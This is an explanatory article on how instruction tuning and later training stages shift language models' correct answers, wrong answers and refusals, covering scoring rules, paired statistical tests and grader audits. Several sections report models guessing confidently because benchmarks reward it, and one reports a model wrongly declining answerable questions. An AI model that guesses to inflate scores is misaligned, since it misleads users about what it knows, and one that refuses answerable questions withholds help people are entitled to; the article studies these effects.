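# How instruction tuning changes correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in open language models

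## What is instruction tuning, and what separates a base model from its tuned version?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from worked examples to respond to requests. It follows pretraining, a far longer stage in which the model learns only to continue text. Many developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) publish both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and a tuned release, usually with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. When given the same factual questions, the two models usually produce different numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what the models know, but some of it arises because the base model was never trained to answer questions.

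A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in real text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string.

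A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. On the web, an answer often follows a question, but so does another question, as on an exam sheet, or a change of subject. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a model that tends to continue patterns may follow with "Give me a recipe for cake", a sensible continuation that doesn't help the person who wanted the recipe.

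How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without any surrounding prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the outputs into attempts to answer and continuations of the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models attempted an answer every time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B attempted answers more often when the question was placed in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The same template reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 38.2% to 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen pretraining data already contained questions joined to their answers. A base model's score depends partly on the prompt around the question.

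### Pairs, template and loss

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), starts from the base model's weights and a dataset of instructions, each paired with a response the developers would like to see. People write some of the responses, and other language models generate many of the rest.

One pair might match the tiramisu request with a response that begins "Tiramisu is made by" and goes on to the ingredients. Another might match "How do I get past the lock on my neighbour's front door?" with the refusal "I can't help with that, because entering someone's home without permission is illegal." Most refusals in the safety-tuning dataset that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines also begin by declining and then give a reason.

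Software then wraps each pair in a chat template, a fixed format with one marker before the user's text, another before the assistant's, and a token that ends the response. When someone later uses the model, software puts their question in the same template and stops just after the assistant marker, so the model is likely to continue with a response. The wording of the markers seems to matter little. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, their conclusions still held.

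What remains is next-token training with one restriction, that only the response tokens count towards the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For an instruction x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction:

L = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. If an update raises the second token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the product rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31. Training averages the loss over the dataset and repeats such updates, usually making at most a few passes if the dataset is large.

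Developers usually leave the instruction out of the loss, but some include it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of how the company built its SmolLM3 model, explains that the instruction is left out because a model trained on every token also learns to autocomplete users' queries. Leaving it out raised scores by a few points on most tests. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that including the instruction tokens can help, mainly when the dataset is small or pairs long instructions with short responses.

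Training with this formula raises the probability of the tokens in the example, whether the example is the recipe or the refusal. The formula has no term for whether the response is true or whether the model could have produced a correct answer by itself. A model therefore learns to decline by the same imitation that teaches it to give recipes, and the developers' choice of examples determines how many refusals are in its training data. In the SFT data for Tülu 3, another Ai2 family, about 111,000 of 939,344 prompts, or 12%, concern safety or requests that a model should not comply with (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*).

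### Why "base against instruct" is rarely a clean test

Few developers stop after SFT. Lambert and colleagues applied SFT to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, then added two more training stages. Many open recipes now use a similar sequence.

The first is preference optimisation, here done with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has one prompt and two responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The preference need not come from a person. For part of the Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family.

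The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates a response to a problem, a program checks it, and the model receives a fixed reward if the response passes. In the Tülu 3 recipe, the problems are mathematics questions and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. Unlike in SFT, the training signal depends on whether the model's own output passes the check.

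The later stages change scores a good deal, raising some and lowering others. The figures below are from the two Ai2 reports. PopQA consists of short factual questions, TruthfulQA of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MATH of competition problems. The safety score is an average over several tests. Test settings differ between the two families, so scores are best compared along each row.

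| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

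Comparing a base model only with its finished version can misstate the effect of instruction tuning, because later training stages also change the scores. Between Llama 3.1 8B and the finished Tülu 3 8B, 12 points of the gain on MATH came after instruction tuning, and the safety score fell by nearly 8 points after SFT. The Olmo 3 model gained 4 points on PopQA in one stage and lost more than 6 in the next, and a comparison of the first and last models would show neither change.

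The remedy is to compare consecutive checkpoints, the weights saved at the end of each stage. A handful of open model families make this possible. Lambert and colleagues released the SFT, DPO and final weights of Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released the training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 has the same stages at 7 and 32 billion. The model card *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* provides a checkpoint for every step of that model's post-training, which is all training after the base model.

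Even with these releases, comparing checkpoints takes some care. Hugging Face gave SmolLM3 extra training on reasoning text before SFT, so its SFT checkpoint is best compared with the checkpoint from that intermediate step, not with the base model two steps away. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so the base model has already seen the kind of material used in SFT. They also started SFT for the Instruct version from another tuned model, Olmo 3 Think, which had learned to write out long reasoning before answering. Ettinger and colleagues report that starting from Think raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8 in an intermediate 7B model. The step from Olmo 3 Base to the Instruct SFT checkpoint thus contains two rounds of supervised tuning, the first of which taught something quite different from short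 answers. Tülu 3 had only one SFT run from the base weights, though Meta has not published what data went into those weights.

### Three kinds of unanswered question

A model can fail to give an answer for very different reasons. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals mainly into those involving things a model should not do and those involving things it cannot do.

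A safety refusal belongs on the "should not" side because the request looks harmful or breaks a rule, as with the neighbour's lock. A knowledge refusal belongs on the "cannot" side. For example, a model asked about an election held after its training data ends may respond that it has no information on the result. The "cannot" side also includes questions with no possible answer. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* gives the example "Name Earth's two moons". Requests that a model lacks the means to carry out belong here too, such as asking a text-only model to draw a picture.

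A non-answer is neither of these. A base model that follows the tiramisu request with a request for a cake recipe, or that produces a page of further exam questions, isn't refusing. Base models often produce such output, and a grader that has only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" will mark it "incorrect", just as it would a confident false statement.

These categories sometimes overlap. Von Recum and colleagues describe a user asking a text-only model for a graphic image, which the model both cannot and should not provide, and they abandoned mutually exclusive categories because of such cases. The expected responses in Ai2's scheme range from a flat "I cannot assist with this" to an admission of inability to an answer with a disclaimer, which is hardly a refusal. For factual question sets, the distinction is still usually clear enough to be useful. A rise in knowledge refusals may mean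 that a model has become more careful, whereas a fall in non-answers mainly means that it has learned the format.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much a model learns from the pairing of instructions with responses by removing the instructions. In their method, called response tuning, they kept the template and the loss but replaced each instruction with an empty string, so the model learns what responses look like but not which response goes with which request. They tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and an early OLMo 7B, on the 1,030 examples in a small dataset called LIMA. A judge model then compared the results with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, with a correction for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%.

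The response-tuned models won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama and 43.7% for OLMo. The untouched base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

Responses that restate the request could reintroduce the pairing between the two. Slightly under 10% of the LIMA responses did so, but with the restatements largely removed, the OLMo figure was still 43.3%. The base models' pretraining data may also have included instruction data. This can't be ruled out for Llama-2, but the early OLMo model behaved the same way, and its developers had not intentionally included any.

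Hewitt and colleagues favour the explanation that the base model already maps instructions to responses. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response for some other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. On this account, the base model already ranks the right response above good responses to other instructions, but it ranks continuations that are not responses above both, and tuning makes those continuations less likely. Cruder interventions had part of the same effect. Tuning on only poems gave Llama a 22.9% win rate on general requests, and three handwritten rules (end sooner, avoid repetition, shift the probabilities of 15 words) gave 24.4%. Tuning on chess games, however, left it at 2.1%, no better than the base model.

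An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran the same kind of experiment on four newer models and three datasets, using both human raters and a judge model. Raters accepted 90% of the responses from response-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Models trained with the instructions as well as the responses met more of the detailed requirements in a prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 77% with instructions and 69% without. An and colleagues also mixed 100 to 500 refusals of unsafe requests, each with its reason, into sets of 1,000 responses. Although the models never saw the requests that had prompted those refusals, they refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on full pairs, but needed more examples to do so.

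These results suggest that instruction tuning mostly selects among ways of responding that pretraining made available. They do not establish how tuning affects accuracy, because win rates measure which response a judge preferred, and a judge can prefer a fluent wrong answer. The evidence for selection also comes mostly from small datasets. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct used over two million prompts, many of them with worked mathematics and code, and tuning at that scale may well teach new skills.

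Selecting a way of responding also changes the number of correct answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers to test what information the models' internal states contained. In every model, the classifiers identified whether statements containing a negation were true with accuracy at or near the maximum, yet several base models answered badly and the tuned versions answered well. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, tuning made their answers worse on average, although the classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text. In the two model families with a checkpoint for every stage, Laubrock traced the change to supervised tuning.

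## How are correct answers, wrong answers and refusals counted and compared?

Researchers who compare a base model with its tuned version ask both the same questions and label each reply as correct, wrong or unanswered. Unanswered replies include refusals and other non-answers. Dividing each count by the number of questions gives three shares, c, w and u, which sum to one, so one share cannot change without changing another. If tuning lowers the unanswered share, the correct and wrong shares together must rise by the same amount, and a large part of the comparison is measuring how much each one changes.

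In an invented example, a base model and its tuned version receive the same 1,000 factual questions. The base model gets 400 right and 350 wrong, and leaves 250 unanswered. The tuned model gets 450 right and 500 wrong, and leaves 50 unanswered.

| Measure | Formula | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Coverage | c + w | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Attempted accuracy | c / (c + w) | 53.3% | 47.4% |
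| Prudence | c + u | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all not correct | w / (w + u) | 58.3% | 90.9% |

Accuracy rose, but attempted accuracy and prudence fell, and wrong answers now make up nearly all responses that are not correct. These figures are all right, but they treat unanswered questions differently.

Most leaderboards publish accuracy, which counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy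 was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

Attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly. A model that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right scores 100%, so the figure means little without coverage, the share of questions attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the SimpleQA benchmark, reports attempted accuracy as "correct given attempted". GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. GPT-4o answered more of the full set correctly (38.2% against 28.9%), but Claude was right more often when it attempted an answer (44.5% against less than 39%).

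Wei and colleagues also combine accuracy and attempted accuracy into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. In the invented example, the F-score is 45.7% for the base model and 46.2% for the tuned one, so it ranks them in the same order as accuracy. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score can reward guessing. One more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a guess with a 23% chance of being right would raise the base model's expected score in the example.

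*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the source of both prudence and the share of wrong answers among all that are not correct. Both measures can identify a model that has stopped declining to answer. But the name "prudence" is too generous, because the measure also counts output that is no answer at all. A base model that replies with a page of exam questions gets the same credit as one that admits ignorance. The share of wrong answers among those not correct does not reflect how often the model is right. A model with 990 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 unanswered would score 90%, almost the same as the tuned model in the example. Reporting refusals and non-answers as separate counts, next to the three shares, avoids most of these problems.

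### A score that charges for wrong answers

None of these measures lets a user set how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose does so with a threshold t, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

U = (correct − t/(1 − t) × wrong) / n

A correct answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty makes t the break-even point. If an answer has probability p of being right, attempting it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which does not match its own formula.)

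| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | U, base model | U, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.65 | −1.05 |

At t = 0 the score is plain accuracy, and the tuned model scores higher. The two models tie at t = 0.25, because the tuned model attempts 200 more questions than the base model and gets 50 more right, and 50/200 is 0.25. The tuned model is therefore better for a user who would accept answers with less than a 25% chance of being right, and the base model is better for a stricter user. How strict to be depends on how good or bad a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal would each be for the user.

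The same score equals coverage × (attempted accuracy − t) / (1 − t), so a model scores better than it would by refusing every question only if its attempted accuracy is above t. At t = 0.75, both models in the example have attempted accuracy well below t, and the base model scores higher mainly because it attempts fewer questions.

Some papers use an equivalent scale on which a wrong answer earns 0 and an unanswered question earns t. Models rank the same on both scales, but a model that declines every question scores t on this one, so a score of 0.6 can be good on one scale and poor on the other.

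Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the rule as a threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. Anyone can also apply the formula afterwards to replies that models gave without that instruction. This describes the replies fairly but doesn't test whether a model can follow a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 tuned checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 families and found that a higher threshold did not make them decline more often on average.

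### Following each question through both models

Totals show how many questions ended up under each label, but not which ones moved. Since both models received the same questions, a transition table can show this. Each row holds the questions that got one label from the base model, and the columns show what the tuned model did with them. For the invented example:

| | Tuned: correct | Tuned: wrong | Tuned: refused | Total |
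|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: correct | 340 | 50 | 10 | 400 |
| Base: wrong | 60 | 275 | 15 | 350 |
| Base: unanswered | 50 | 175 | 25 | 250 |
| Total | 450 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |

The tuned model gained 110 correct answers on questions the base model had missed or refused, but lost 60 that the base model had answered correctly, for a net gain of 50. Someone who relied on the base model for those 60 questions would find the tuned model worse, even though it answers more questions correctly overall.

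The table also shows that the fall in attempted accuracy comes entirely from questions that only one model attempted. The totals alone could make it look like lost knowledge. On the 725 questions that both models attempted, the base model got 390 right (53.8%) and the tuned model 400 (55.2%), so tuning did no overall harm there. The tuned model also attempted 225 questions that the base model had left unanswered, and got only 50 of them right (22%). It refused 25 that the base model had attempted, 10 of which the base model had answered correctly.

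The same totals could also arise without the loss of any correct answers. Suppose the tuned model had repeated all of the base model's correct and wrong answers, and had also answered 200 of the remaining 250 questions, 50 correctly and 150 wrongly. The totals would still be 450 correct answers, 500 wrong answers and 50 refusals.

#### Is the difference larger than chance?

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the questions on which the two models differ. To compare correct with not correct, it takes the 110 gains and the 60 losses and ignores the other 830 questions. If tuning made no difference to accuracy, each of the 170 changed questions would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The statistic is

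(110 − 60)² / (110 + 60) = 2,500 / 170 = 14.7

Values above 3.84 arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 14.7 or more arises about once in 8,000 comparisons. So the rise in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be in the set. The size of the rise is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

A test that treated the two sets of replies as answers to unrelated questions would give a statistic of only 5.1, because it would not account for the models mostly agreeing. In the other version of the example, with 50 gains and no losses, McNemar's statistic would be 50. McNemar's test can't be run from published totals alone, which is a good reason for researchers to release the label of every reply.

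The test compares two categories, so it must be run more than once to cover three labels. When answers are grouped as wrong or not wrong, 225 became wrong after tuning and 75 stopped being wrong, which gives a statistic of 75. In this example, the evidence that tuning added wrong answers is far stronger than the evidence that it added right ones.

The test doesn't suit attempted accuracy, because the two models attempt different questions. Resampling can provide an interval for the difference instead. Each resample consists of 1,000 questions drawn at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping both models' replies to each question together. The difference is recalculated for each of a few thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of these differences is the interval. Moon used 2,000 resamples, the same ones for every checkpoint.

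Some changes in a transition table may come from chance rather than tuning. A model that samples tokens at random can answer a question on one run and decline it on the next. Moon put 100 questions to each of four finished models five times, with a threshold stated in the prompt. OLMo 2 either answered all five times or declined all five times on 82% of the questions, but Olmo 3 did so on only 45%. Always choosing the most probable token removes this variation. Otherwise, a transition table comparing two runs of the same model shows how much change to expect from chance.

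### Grading the replies

Every figure so far depends on how replies were labelled, and graders make mistakes. The simplest graders are text rules. Phrase matching labels a reply a refusal if it contains wording such as "I don't know". Answer matching searches for the reference answer or a listed alias. Zhou and colleagues used hand-written rules to grade about 4.2 million replies, which were too many to read. Moon's rule labels a reply a refusal if its first sentence contains any of ten phrases, including "not sure" and "unknown". It marks any other reply correct if it contains the answer and wrong otherwise.

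Rules like this take little compute and give the same result every time, but they misclassify some ordinary sentences. Wei and colleagues use the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Moon's rule would label "I'm not sure, but I think it was Wout Weghorst" a refusal. It would mark "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" correct because the right name appears in it. It would count a suggestion to look the match up online as wrong because the suggestion contains neither a listed phrase nor the answer.

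A model grader, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply and returns a label, can do better. In the SimpleQA template, a reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A reply that contradicts the reference is incorrect, even if the contradiction is hedged. A reply that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted". The template wording that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reproduces permits hedging and guessing as long as the reply contains the full answer and nothing false. The template would therefore reverse all three labels that the phrase rule gave on the football question.

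The label "not attempted" covers more than refusals. Under the template's definition, it also applies when a base model outputs a page of exam questions, so the label alone cannot separate refusals from other non-answers.

Other papers have changed the wording in ways that move replies between labels. The grader prompt in *Cortex* (2026) labels vague replies "not attempted" but incomplete ones "incorrect". If a question asked for an exact date and the reply gave only the right month and year, it would be "not attempted" by the SimpleQA definition and "incorrect" by the *Cortex* one. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the prompt forbids "not attempted" for any attempt, even a random guess. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) assigns "not attempted" whenever the grader fails to return a proper label, which adds the grader's failures to the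 model's apparent refusals. The share of unanswered questions can be compared across papers only if their grading prompts are comparable.

#### How often graders are right

Wei and colleagues informally checked the grader by reading 300 graded replies, 100 from each label, and disagreed with it on two. In another check, a human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. A manual review found that 15 of those 56 were right, so grader errors affected 1.5% of all the answers but made up over a quarter of the apparent mistakes. Grader errors may account for a larger share of the recorded mistakes when a model is more accurate. The paper also estimates that the reference answers are faulty for about 3% of questions.

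Moon ran a more careful audit, labelling 300 replies without seeing which model or grader they came from. Of these, 240 were a random sample and 60 were replies on which the main model grader and the text rule had disagreed. A Claude model labelled the same replies separately and agreed with Moon on 97.3% of them. Moon then settled the eight disagreements. The table below gives kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce.

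| Grader | Agreement, 240 random replies | Kappa | Agreement, 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B with the SimpleQA template | 97.1% | 0.95 | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b with the same template | 95.4% | 0.93 | 83.3% |
| Phrase and answer matching | 83.8% | 0.74 | 10.0% |

The 10% comes from replies chosen because the graders disagreed, so it is not a typical error rate. The model grader was nearly always right when the two conflicted. The audit supports using model graders for tuned models that give short factual answers. It did not measure how well any grader handles the rambling output of a base model, because all 12 checkpoints had been through at least SFT.

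The text rule failed mainly because many models leave a question unanswered without using a stock phrase. When the finished Tülu 3 model was given a prompt with a threshold of 0.75, the model grader counted about 5% of questions as unanswered, while the text rule counted 0.2%. For the finished Olmo 3 model, Moon kept the marking of right and wrong answers fixed and changed only how refusals were identified. U was −0.27 with the model grader's labels and −0.54 with the text rule's.

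A poor grader can reverse the direction of a result. Suppose all 250 unanswered replies from the base model in the invented example are stray text with no refusal phrase. A text rule marks them wrong, which raises the base model's wrong answers from 350 to 600. The tuned model's 50 refusals use the usual phrases, so its count of wrong answers stays at 500. Wrong answers then appear to fall from 60% to 50%, when they actually rose from 35% to 50%.

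Model graders can err in the other direction. Moon tested the SmolLM3 checkpoint from just before SFT, and 99% of its replies hit the length limit. The grader counted about three-quarters of the replies as unanswered. That left few wrong answers, so the checkpoint scored +0.16 at t = 0.75, against −1.08 after SFT. Moon attributes the positive score to the cut-off replies rather than to good judgement. A comparison that includes a base model should report how many replies hit the length limit, and someone should read a sample of the unanswered ones.

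### Questions with no right answer

The questions discussed so far all have answers, so a refusal is at best harmless, but for some questions a refusal is the right response. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds: questions without an agreed answer, questions that leave out a needed detail or have an unclear aim, questions built on a false premise, and matters of opinion. For these questions, a refusal should count as a success and any confident answer as an error, which is the reverse of how they count toward accuracy.

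A combined score for answerable and unanswerable questions depends on the proportion of each in the test. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports the two types separately. Li and Gu took a fully post-trained Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and trained it further on a single problem that lacked a necessary fact. Its overall score on 744 questions rose from 66.9% to 86.6%. On unanswerable questions it rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, but on answerable ones it fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model wrongly declined 3.2% of those. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable. If only one in ten had been, the same results on each type would have raised the overall score by less than one point.

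Gourabathina and colleagues use abstain accuracy, which covers both types. It is the share of all questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and declining, where declining is correct if the answer would have been wrong. The three counts are not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how the model would have answered the questions it declined. Moon obtained such answers by asking again with an instruction never to abstain. This combined measure still hides differences between the two types. For the five existing methods that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, average abstain accuracy was between 0.135 and 0.205 lower on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on those without them.

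### Multiple choice without a way out

Many benchmarks don't let a model decline to answer. In a common form of multiple-choice testing, software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as its answer. Because the model writes no text, it can't refuse, and every question counts as answered (100% coverage).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.01, and most of the remaining 0.80 goes to "I", the start of "I don't know". The test still records A as the answer, with a confidence of 50% if software rescales the four letters' probabilities to sum to one. Moon found that the four letters together held less than half of the probability in 3% of cases for the finished OLMo 2 model and 37% for Tülu 3 after preference optimisation. The rest of the probability does not necessarily belong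 to refusals, because a model may instead be about to write "The answer is", and the letter probabilities don't show which.

Forced choice also gives models credit for lucky guesses on questions they would otherwise leave unanswered. If the 1,000 questions in the invented example had four options each, and each model guessed at random on the ones it had left unanswered, the base model would gain 62.5 right answers on average and the tuned model 12.5. Both would then have an expected accuracy of 46.25%, and the test would show no difference.

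## Does instruction tuning make a model more accurate?

Instruction-tuned models tend to score higher than their base models on mathematics and on tasks that require a set answer format. Results on factual recall conflict, and a few tuned models do much worse than their base models. These comparisons depend a lot on how researchers prompt the base model.

### Prompting a base model fairly

A bare question, or zero-shot prompt, suits a tuned model because the model was trained on questions and requests. For a base model, researchers often use a few-shot prompt, which puts several questions and their answers before the real question so that an answer in the same form is the most likely continuation. They can also use a completion prompt, an unfinished sentence that the fact would naturally complete, such as "The total area of Vygozero is" (Vygozero is a Russian lake).

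Adding a chat template is a separate choice, and it can lower a base model's score, as it did for Liu and colleagues' mathematics model, whose score fell to zero. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case. The study measured how much general knowledge was lost in specialised models such as Qwen2.5-Coder, a Qwen base model with further pretraining on code. With a chat template and no examples, the losses looked large. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue into computer code, sometimes with the answer inside the code, where the scoring software had trouble finding it. With worked examples in the prompt, the losses were much smaller.

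Worked examples teach the model the format, but on a test of truthfulness or safety they also show it the behavior being tested. For this reason, Harmon and colleagues left TruthfulQA and a safety benchmark out of every comparison with a base model.

Scoring methods also differ between base and tuned models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, explains that evaluators more often score base models by comparing the probabilities of candidate answers, and usually score tuned models by looking for an exact match in the text the model writes. Under exact match, a reply in the wrong format counts as a wrong answer.

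Learning the answer format alone can raise accuracy substantially. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) applied supervised tuning to the 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, and tested it on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Training on one example per task raised the share of replies that were allowed labels from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from 13% to 43%. A program they wrote to pick an allowed label at random scored 42.6%, so the 30-point gain in accuracy required no skill beyond giving an allowed label. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, so tuning did add some real skill.

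Giving the base and instruction-tuned versions the same prompt shows how the change in weights affected accuracy under that prompt, but any one prompt will suit one version better. Giving each version its own best prompt shows the accuracy a user could get from it, provided the researchers choose the prompts using questions they don't then score. The two comparisons can disagree, so a careful study reports both.

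### Lists of facts, with deliberately unequal prompts

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) deliberately gave base and instruction-tuned models different prompts. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the Academy Awards that *All Quiet on the Western Front* won. The prompts for base models included worked examples in a minimal chat template, while those for tuned models contained only the instructions and the question. They reasoned that, without examples, a base model might fail because of the required format even on questions it could otherwise answer.

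Each reply received an F1 score, which combines the share of its listed items that are right with the share of the reference items that it includes. A perfect reply scores 100. A model grader compared the listed items with the reference items.

| Pair | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
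| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.2 |

The tuned release was more accurate than the base model in all three pairs, even though only the base model was given examples to follow. The tuned releases reflect everything their developers did after pretraining, so the gain may not come from instruction tuning alone.

Part of the gain still comes from format. Software had to extract the list items before the grader could judge them, and 13.9% of the Gemma base model's replies contained no list, compared with 2.0% for the tuned release. If those replies all scored zero, excluding them would raise the base model's average only to about 10.6, so missing lists explain perhaps a fifth of the gap. They explain none of the gap for the smaller Qwen pair, because the base model left out the list slightly less often than the tuned release. However, that base model mixed two list styles in 34% of its replies,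 compared with 11% after tuning, and the effect of this on the score is harder to estimate.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran changed both the prompt and the training, so their results don't support their conclusion that the design isolates the effect of the training stage. In their tests, a few worked examples were not enough to make these base models as accurate as the tuned ones. Completion prompts might have narrowed the gap. On simpler facts, another team found that such prompts made some base models much more accurate than the tuned ones.

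### The "instruction tax"

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry to LM-KBC, a contest in which a language model of at most 32 billion parameters must supply facts without search or further training. To choose a model, they ran a quick test on 100 places whose areas they knew. They tried several wordings, such as "The area of X is", and sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question. An answer was correct if it was within 5% of the true area, and a model's score was the share of questions on which its most frequent answer was correct.

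The base version of Google's gemma-3-27b scored 0.88, and its tuned release scored 0.59 through the chat interface. To check whether the chat prompt had lowered the score, Khalil and Mourad also gave the tuned release the base model's completion prompts, and it scored 0.58. They repeated the probe on three other pairs of base and tuned models.

| Pair | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
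|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The "ceiling" is the share of questions for which the right answer appears in at least one sample. No method of choosing among the samples can beat it. Of 100 questions, the base gemma-3-27b got 88 right by vote and had a ceiling of 95, so the right answer appeared in at least one sample for 7 of the 12 questions it missed. For the tuned release, it appeared for only 10 of the 41 missed questions. In the two pairs with small gaps, the ceiling barely differed between the base and tuned models.

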